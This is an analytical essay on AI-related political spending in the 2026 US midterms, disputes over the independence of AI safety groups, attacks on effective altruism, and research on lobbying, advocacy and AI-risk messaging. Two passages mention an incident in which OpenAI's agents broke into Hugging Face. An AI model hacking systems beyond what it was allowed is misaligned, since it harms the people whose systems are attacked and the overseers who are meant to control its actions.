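Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Other large donors included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna and the investor Ron Conway.

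*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake, a Super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, as the model for AI spending in the midterms. Fairshake raised a huge sum, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules and supported friendly ones in both parties. This method relies partly on fear, because a candidate who has seen a colleague face millions of dollars of hostile advertising may decide to say nothing about the subject. Spending records cannot show how many candidates have done so.

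Public First, the main network on the other side, launched a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money was not spent on elections. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Fear of Leading the Future also led some people to donate against it. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after he saw the network's early fundraising. He did not want AI money to silence candidates the way he thought cryptocurrency money had in 2024.

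By October 2026 the safety side was raising more new money. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future received no donations between July and September. Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected, and one of Conway's employees said Conway regretted giving. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group that technology workers support, had raised $11.7 million for its Super PAC and 501(c)(4) group. Another new committee, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave a further $3 million to a Super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a California politician known for his work on AI safety. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, whose reporting seems to have encouraged OpenAI's staff to object, but they took most of these figures from official filings.

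Published totals for the election vary widely because they measure different things:

| Who counted | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center, September | Gifts from AI companies and rich individuals on both sides to Super PACs and groups that hide their donors | Over $180 million |
| Tech Influence Watch, cited by Stan in November | Spending by AI Super PACs on 68 seats in Congress | $79 million |
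| Sledge, October | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in primaries | $50.7 million |
| Curi, October | Spending by AI safety groups and individual donors | $48 million |
| Hashim and Irwin, October | Spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates | $28.4 million |

The last two totals suggest that the safety side outspent Leading the Future, although Curi's figure covers individuals as well as committees. Leading the Future began with more than $100 million, had spent $28.4 million by mid-October and had just over $20 million left, so about $50 million is unaccounted for in these figures. Donors may have pledged some of the original sum but never paid it, and some may have gone on staff or on campaigns that these totals leave out.

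### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in June for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of the two networks' spending on primaries.

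Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had helped defeat one of its best-known opponents and shown other candidates that it could help defeat them too. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate still lost. At most, its spending showed other politicians that they would have help if Leading the Future attacked them.

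### How the candidates fared on November 3

After the primaries, the networks avoided most close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

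Spending on safe seats makes a committee look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, which advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to losing candidates.

Among close general elections, Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where two linked Super PACs spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

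The elections also went badly for Republicans in general, with Democrats winning control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Stan cites a tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those on the safety side. Republicans in close races might therefore have lost regardless of their views on AI.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives another widely quoted count, in which candidates supported by cryptocurrency and AI Super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. But cryptocurrency groups supplied about $170 million of the $250 million, and they lost $64 million in Ohio alone, so the count is weak evidence about AI spending.

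Before the election, Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, proposed her own test: candidates who took AI industry money and opposed real regulation would have to lose, and people would have to see the money as a central reason. The South Carolina result meets the first condition and, given Andrews's nickname for her opponent, perhaps the second. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those votes are better evidence of what people thought, because voters weren't also choosing between parties, but they were about data centres rather than the risks that most AI safety donors worry about.

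The election is stronger evidence against Leading the Future's strategy than for its opponents' strategy. The network wanted to make politicians afraid to regulate AI, but in June it helped elect one who supports regulation. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The safety committees backed the more popular position, so many of their candidates might have adopted it without their support. Their strategy also turned some possible allies against them. Guardrails Alliance opposed some Democrats, and others in the party warned that this could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

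### The charge that independent groups serve Anthropic

In September 2026 several critics argued that the organisations warning about AI were less independent than they claimed. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made the case in the conservative Washington Examiner. Bass (2026) made it most bluntly, in a post on X that called for Congress to investigate. His argument has four steps:

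1. Good Ventures owns Anthropic shares, which Bass values at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million early in 2025.
2. Good Ventures pays for much of the AI safety field, including METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Amodei has proposed METR as an outside evaluator of Anthropic.
3. The same donors support the Tarbell Center, which helps journalists cover AI. Alarming articles lead to demands for regulation, and regulation would create more work for METR.
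4. All these organisations would suffer if Anthropic failed, so none of them can judge it fairly.

Bass has a point about evaluators. An organisation that assesses a company should not depend on a donor who profits when it does well, even if nobody tries to influence the result. METR would also gain from a law that made outside evaluation compulsory, whoever owned shares in the companies being evaluated.

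Bass's evidence doesn't show that the evaluator, METR, is "on Anthropic's payroll", as he writes. He describes a donor that owns Anthropic shares, and METR could receive its grants without Anthropic having any say in them. The donor also has mixed interests, because a higher share price would give it more to spend, but a strict evaluation could delay a model and lower the price. Bass assumes that alarm about AI always helps Anthropic, but it could lead to a law that stops the company's most profitable work.

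Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) presents a similar circle of companies, donors, evaluators and journalists, and compares it with earlier efforts to police speech on social media. It says that safety organisations "produce and interpret alarming incidents". They do interpret incidents, but they did not produce the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The article also criticises METR's chief executive for having supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR's tests are sound.

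In October, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement was paying for coverage of AI. Such articles may be accurate, but a donor can still influence which subjects reporters have time to investigate. A newspaper can partly address this by naming the donor beside each article.

### The attacks on effective altruism

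The Trump administration targeted the donors' beliefs more than their investments. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill began it in 2009 with a pledge to give at least 10 per cent of one's income to the most effective charities. Many of its followers later came to worry about AI, and some went to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

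*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collects the attacks on effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous". Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 comment in which Amodei judged an adult's death to be perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's.

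Critics of the campaign call it a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. The movement is easy to attack because 70 per cent of respondents to a 2024 survey of its members leaned left, and some members have unusual views. Even if members are wrong about how to compare deaths, they can still be right that a model is unsafe. Donors such as Eliosoff, who is active in the movement in New York, have also supported Republicans.

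The attacks do not seem to have persuaded the public. In a poll during the campaign, 63 per cent of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The attacks also did not stop the government from acting. In October the administration's Super Intelligence Force asked Michael himself to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. The year's AI accidents may have had more influence than the attacks.

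### Disagreement within the field

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the company's decision in February to drop its promises of a unilateral pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

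An organisation trying to protect Anthropic's share price would have been unlikely to attack the company that week. The statement is good evidence that the field does not act as one body on Anthropic's behalf. It is weaker evidence about any particular evaluator, because the signers also included people who want faster AI development, and the Center for AI Safety's actions do not show how METR would act.

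Employees of AI companies also disagree with their employers, so their donations do not always serve the company. Curi's total for the safety side includes donations from a researcher at OpenAI, whose president was the best-known backer of Leading the Future. Most AI company employees still have a financial interest, however, because they own shares.

### What organisations do to protect their independence

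The simplest protection is to refuse money from AI companies. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest and is easy to explain, just as the Nuclear Threat Initiative can say that it takes no money from the US government. But the rule would not have addressed Bass's complaint, which is about a foundation's shares. A stricter rule would also exclude donors with large investments in AI, and few organisations could afford it. CSET, by contrast, has accepted money from Google.org.

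Many organisations publish their donors instead. FAR.AI names its main supporters, and CSET also gives a range for the size of each gift. A list of names without amounts is less useful, because a donor who gives 90 per cent of the funding looks the same as one who gives 1 per cent. Voluntary disclosure also misses the groups with the most to hide. The Campaign Legal Center wants the law to require more disclosure of election money. It regards the political gifts of both Anthropic and OpenAI's president as attempts to buy influence.

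Anthropic gave to Public First's non-profit rather than its Super PACs, and barred the non-profit from using the money on elections. This condition has limited effect if the recipient can move other donors' money to elections. Suppose a network plans to spend $10 million on lobbying and $10 million on elections. If it receives another $10 million for lobbying alone, it can move the original lobbying money and spend $20 million on elections without breaking the condition. Giving to the non-profit can also make the money harder to trace, because a 501(c)(4) group can keep its donors private.

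Leaving campaigning to separate groups works better for research organisations, which can then keep their tax status and their access to both parties. This does not cover what their staff do privately. Curi names Aryan Bhatt, a researcher at Redwood, among the political donors. His gifts were his own, but a company that dislikes one of Redwood's findings could use them to cast doubt on that finding. Redwood could ask staff who investigate AI companies not to give to candidates, but this would limit what they may do as citizens.

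## What comparative studies find about funding, advocacy and influence

Nine cases are too few to show whether the richer side usually wins, or whether scientists who campaign usually lose the public's trust. Researchers have studied such questions by following random samples of lobbying issues, comparing the histories of whole fields and running experiments on single tactics. In the largest study of lobbying, the richer side won about half the time. Experiments suggest that the public tolerates most advocacy by scientists, and that extreme tactics by one group can make its moderate allies slightly more popular. Much of this evidence comes from climate and animal campaigns, and the few tests of messages about AI risk are recent.

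### Does the richer side win?

Most studies of lobbying focus on well-known disputes, which makes lobbyists look more powerful than they usually are. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this by drawing organisations at random from US lobbying reports, with the busiest ones most likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

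| Result | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 per cent of the issues where the researchers could compare spending, and the side that gave more to election campaigns won 47 per cent of the time. Neither result differs significantly from chance. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

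One reason is that a well-funded campaign alarms its opponents, who then raise money too. Another is that rich and poor organisations often work on the same side. Telephone companies paid the full cost of a campaign to abolish a 3 per cent tax on calls, and recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to make it more sympathetic, but the campaign failed.

Money did help when one side had far more of it, but such gaps existed on only 19 of the 98 issues. Much richer challengers changed the policy in five of twelve cases, while much richer defenders kept it in six of seven. Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated that a side seeking change had a 17 per cent chance of winning at least a modest change within two years if its resources relative to its opponents' were at the 20th percentile, and a 32 per cent chance at the 80th. They found no significant advantage from greater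 resources after four years.

The president's position mattered more. Opposition from the administration cut the challengers' chance of success within two years from 24 to 6 per cent. Truman's withdrawal of support from the May-Johnson bill and Jake Sullivan's role in the chip controls both fit this pattern. The Nunn-Lugar Act is a partial exception because it passed with little help from the White House.

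Money may still have influence that these results do not capture. Organisations spend most when they expect a hard fight, which can hide the effect of their spending. Existing policy may already favour whoever was rich in the past. Money can also decide which issues politicians push. One lobbyist complained that an ally in government had voted the right way but would not press his colleagues to do the same, because he wanted donations from technology companies. The interviews also ended before Super PACs existed, so the results do not cover their spending.

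Other research gives more weight to a few powerful groups. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile the study with political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that leading interest groups' positions affect which policies the government adopts. It argues that total spending by the two sides cancels out, but that a few established groups still have influence. If so, AI safety donors could match their opponents' spending within a year and still lack the standing of an old trade association.

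The advantage of defending existing policy helps explain the mixed record of AI safety groups. Opponents of a ban on state AI laws only had to block a change and succeeded, while the Center for AI Policy needed Congress to make a change and did not get it. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying had begun before the first two-year period of the study and continued after it.

### How donors have built new fields

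Donors may achieve more by spending money years before anyone writes a bill. In his 2017 comparison of young fields, Muehlhauser found that donors had tried most of the obvious ways to help a field grow, and that these often worked. They supported research by paying for conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and new centres, and advocacy by paying for student clubs, local meetings and popular media.

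He chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good histories were available. The fields had very different sources of money:

| Field | Main sources of money | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Foundations and US government agencies, $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s | Bioethicists replaced doctors as the main authorities on medical ethics in the US |
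| Conservative legal movement | A few foundations, with some company money | Centres at leading law schools and a national network of lawyers |
| Geriatrics, the medical care of old people | The Hartford Foundation, $451 million by 2012, among others | Faster growth of a small specialty |
| Environmentalism | Mostly individuals and small donors, with foundation money to start organisations | A mass movement and many new laws |

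Foundation funding for American bioethics appears to have achieved a lot for the money. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. Foundations had helped pay for the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute, whose scholars were ready when courts, government commissions and medical schools wanted experts. But the scholars also had little competition, because the American Medical Association had left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience. The historian Robert Baker, quoted by Muehlhauser, argues that European medical societies kept their authority over the subject and that bioethicists there remained much less important.

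The conservative legal movement succeeded partly because its donors admitted a mistake. They had first funded regional law firms with close ties to local businessmen, and these businessmen dropped their free-market principles whenever government action helped their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised this approach in a report for the Scaife Foundation. Several foundations then moved their money to national organisations and long-term academic work.

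Henry Manne, a law professor, had already begun some of that academic work. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended his economics seminars. Steven Teles, whose history of the movement Muehlhauser relies on, writes that its donors accepted vague, distant goals if they trusted the person in charge. The MacArthur Foundation was much less patient with its nuclear programme.

The environmental movement depended less on a plan. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Large donors paid for very few of the thousands of local events on the first Earth Day in 1970. Senator Henry Jackson developed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, one of the movement's most useful laws, with almost no help from the major environmental groups. The groups later discovered that the law's vague wording let them sue agencies that failed to study the effects of their projects.

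Muehlhauser found that the usual methods often work, but they are probably less reliable than his finding suggests. Historians write about fields that grew, and his published cases are mostly successes, apart from cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. He also spent less than ten hours studying the conservative legal movement.

The bioethics findings conflict less with the lobbying study than they seem to. Bioethicists moved into a subject that doctors had neglected, while lobbyists usually face organised opponents with similar resources. Research on AI risk in 2016 was closer to early bioethics, but AI policy in 2026 is much closer to lobbying, so a donor should expect less from each dollar than the founders of bioethics got.

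### Elite projects and mass movements

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, compare the donors and organisations concerned about catastrophic AI risks with the climate and animal movements. Climate and animal campaigners presented their causes early on as social problems, which gave ordinary people something to do. The first AI risk organisations mostly described a technical problem that only researchers could work on. Their money came from a small group of donors, and by 2023 Open Philanthropy alone had given the field $330 million.

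Campos and Schiff see several dangers in this. A movement with few donors suffers badly when one of them fails, as Sam Bankman-Fried did when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. Friendships between donors and AI company leaders may also make donors reluctant to fund campaigns against those companies. But those connections helped the Center for AI Safety get the heads of nearly all the leading AI companies to sign its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

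The small group at the centre also has trouble learning from its mistakes, because it has no measure of progress like the environmentalists' figures for carbon dioxide or water quality. For example, people in the field still disagree about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped the company develop dangerous technology faster. Defenders say that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say in OpenAI's approach to safety.

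Campos and Schiff therefore suggest learning from movements with a broader base. Their evidence is historical, and other studies only partly support it. Bioethics and the conservative legal movement succeeded without mass membership. Baumgartner and colleagues found that groups with more members were, if anything, very slightly less likely to win.

Campos and Schiff's description of a movement made up mostly of experts is also out of date. By October 2026, climate activists and trade unionists were helping to organise AI protests across the United States.

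### Does advocacy cost a scientist credibility?

Many researchers fear that campaigning will make people doubt their science. John Kotcher, who led an experiment on the question at George Mason University, said in the Eos article *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* that scientific fields put "a lot of normative pressure" on their members to avoid anything resembling advocacy.

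In summer 2014 his team showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes the different versions of the post. Each participant saw one of six:

- recent evidence about climate change;
- the risks and effects of climate change;
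- the advantages and drawbacks of two policies;
- a call for action, without naming any policy;
- a call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants;
- a call to build more nuclear power plants.

Only the call for nuclear power lowered Wilson's credibility. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not noticeably fall after any of the posts, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, written by one of the researchers. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything.

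The nuclear result suggests that people object more to a policy they dislike than to advocacy itself. This is still a guess, because the experiment included only one such policy and participants may simply have been surprised to hear a climate scientist support nuclear power. A survey of about 900 people in the United States and Germany also found that most wanted climate scientists to be more politically active, according to a Scientific American article by one of the survey's researchers.

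A single Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy. Participants did not see the interview, and Wilson never attacked a party or a politician. Participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Wilson was also an older white man, which matches the stereotype of a scientist and may have protected him. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, warned in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) against treating the result as "a green light" to say anything without considering the consequences.

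An AI researcher who asks for independent testing of models is probably in the same position as Wilson asking for cleaner power plants. Calling for a halt to AI development is riskier, because the demand is specific and a halt would cost much more. But the experiment measured the opinions of ordinary adults, while a think tank depends mainly on officials. Some senators attacked the Office of Technology Assessment over missile defence even though the office recommended no policy.

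### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

A radical group could make moderate campaigners look reasonable or make the whole cause look extreme. Earlier studies found either some benefit to moderates or no effect. Most could not separate cause from effect, since a group may turn radical because the moderates are already winning.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) report two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an invented animal rights group that aimed either to improve factory farms or to end all human use of animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured animal blood over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The other experiment used climate groups.

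| Average support for the moderate group | Animal rights experiment | Climate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| After reading about a group with radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.2 |
| After reading about a group with moderate tactics | 5.01 | 69.3 |
| Difference, in standard deviations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Radical tactics helped the moderates in both experiments, but only a little. A difference of 0.14 standard deviations means that if one person were picked at random from those who had read about the radical tactics and one from those who had not, the first would support the moderate group more about 54 per cent of the time. In the climate experiment, people also became slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events.

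In the animal rights experiment, radical aims did not significantly change support for the moderate group, but they lowered support for the radical group itself, which averaged 4.46 with the moderate aim and 2.53 with the radical one. Radical tactics reduced its support by about half as much.

This finding complicates two earlier suggestions. Campos and Schiff list the benefit from radical groups among the advantages that AI safety lacks, but in these experiments the benefit came from threats and disruption, which PauseAI forbids. PauseAI combines a radical aim with lawful protest, which did little for moderates in the experiments. ETC Group's campaign for a nanotechnology moratorium was similar, so the experiments do not directly support the idea that the campaign helped the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies.

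The results also do not show that an AI group would benefit from an ally's violence. Simpson and colleagues point out that participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes the contrast easy to see. In real life, months may pass between news stories, and opponents will try to link the groups. A reader who cannot tell Stop AI from PauseAI will not see a contrast. The experiments measured opinions immediately after reading and did not test how police, companies or legislators would react.

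### Which messages about AI risk work?

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Three messages covered each of six subjects: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

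Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and were worst or second worst in most population groups. Even among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of anything in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. They did not test these explanations in the survey. Films about nuclear war did move the public in the 1980s, they say, because people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many could remember bombed cities.

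The method ranks messages against one another, so one must come last even if all of them are persuasive. It also records what people say would move them, not what they do. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the most popular subject in the survey, may therefore be a poor way to get people to call a senator.

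By the following summer, catastrophic risk seemed easier to discuss. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they heard each message. Its report *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and only then turning to future catastrophes. Engagious found that this sequence worked with all four groups.

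The two studies agree that a campaign should not open with extinction. They differ on whether to mention it at all, perhaps because the Hugging Face incident had given people a real example by 2026. The change in method could also explain the difference, since a few focus groups cannot represent the country.

Researchers disagree about whether the public is becoming more worried about AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the EA Forum, cites a Seismic Foundation survey as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and Scala, who work for that foundation, and their co-authors write that concern held steady at about 60 per cent. The figures may come from different survey questions.

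A better test would show each person only one message, compare the results with those of a group that saw none, and count who then signed a petition or wrote to a politician. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* is a grant proposal to run the first part of such a test, showing different messages to different parts of a representative sample. According to the proposal, there is almost no research on how to turn concern about AI into action.

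Trippenbach and colleagues want to make AI a more prominent issue because they expect politicians to respond. There is reason to doubt this, because Baumgartner and colleagues found in their lobbying study almost no relationship between how much attention an issue received and whether the policy changed. They measured attention from the press and government, not how voters ranked the issue, so public pressure could still matter. But a campaign that makes people worry about jobs may mainly lead to laws about employment.

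### From climate and animals to AI

The lobbying results should apply to AI better than the experiments do, because the 98 issues covered almost everything the federal government does. Their main weakness is that most of the issues were old, with established programmes and familiar opponents. AI policy is newer, and one serious accident could change it faster than the average for those issues.

Conservatives may distrust AI scientists less than the climate experiments suggest. Conservatives distrusted Dr Wilson before he recommended anything, probably because climate change already divided the parties. Engagious, by contrast, found messages about AI that worked with both conservatives and liberals. AI scientists could lose that advantage if one party adopted their cause and the other rejected it.

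Animal campaigns are a useful guide to putting pressure on companies. Henry Spira, an American activist with few resources, threatened the reputations of firms such as Revlon and McDonald's and talked privately with their employees. PauseAI's letter about Google DeepMind also used public embarrassment, but the animal campaigners later had a precise standard to enforce. Under rules by the animal scientist Temple Grandin, a slaughterhouse failed its inspection if more than 1 per cent of cattle were still conscious when workers hoisted them, and McDonald's would then stop buying from it. Most slaughterhouses complied within about a year. AI companies also have large customers who could threaten to leave, but there is no comparable agreed test of whether a model is safe.
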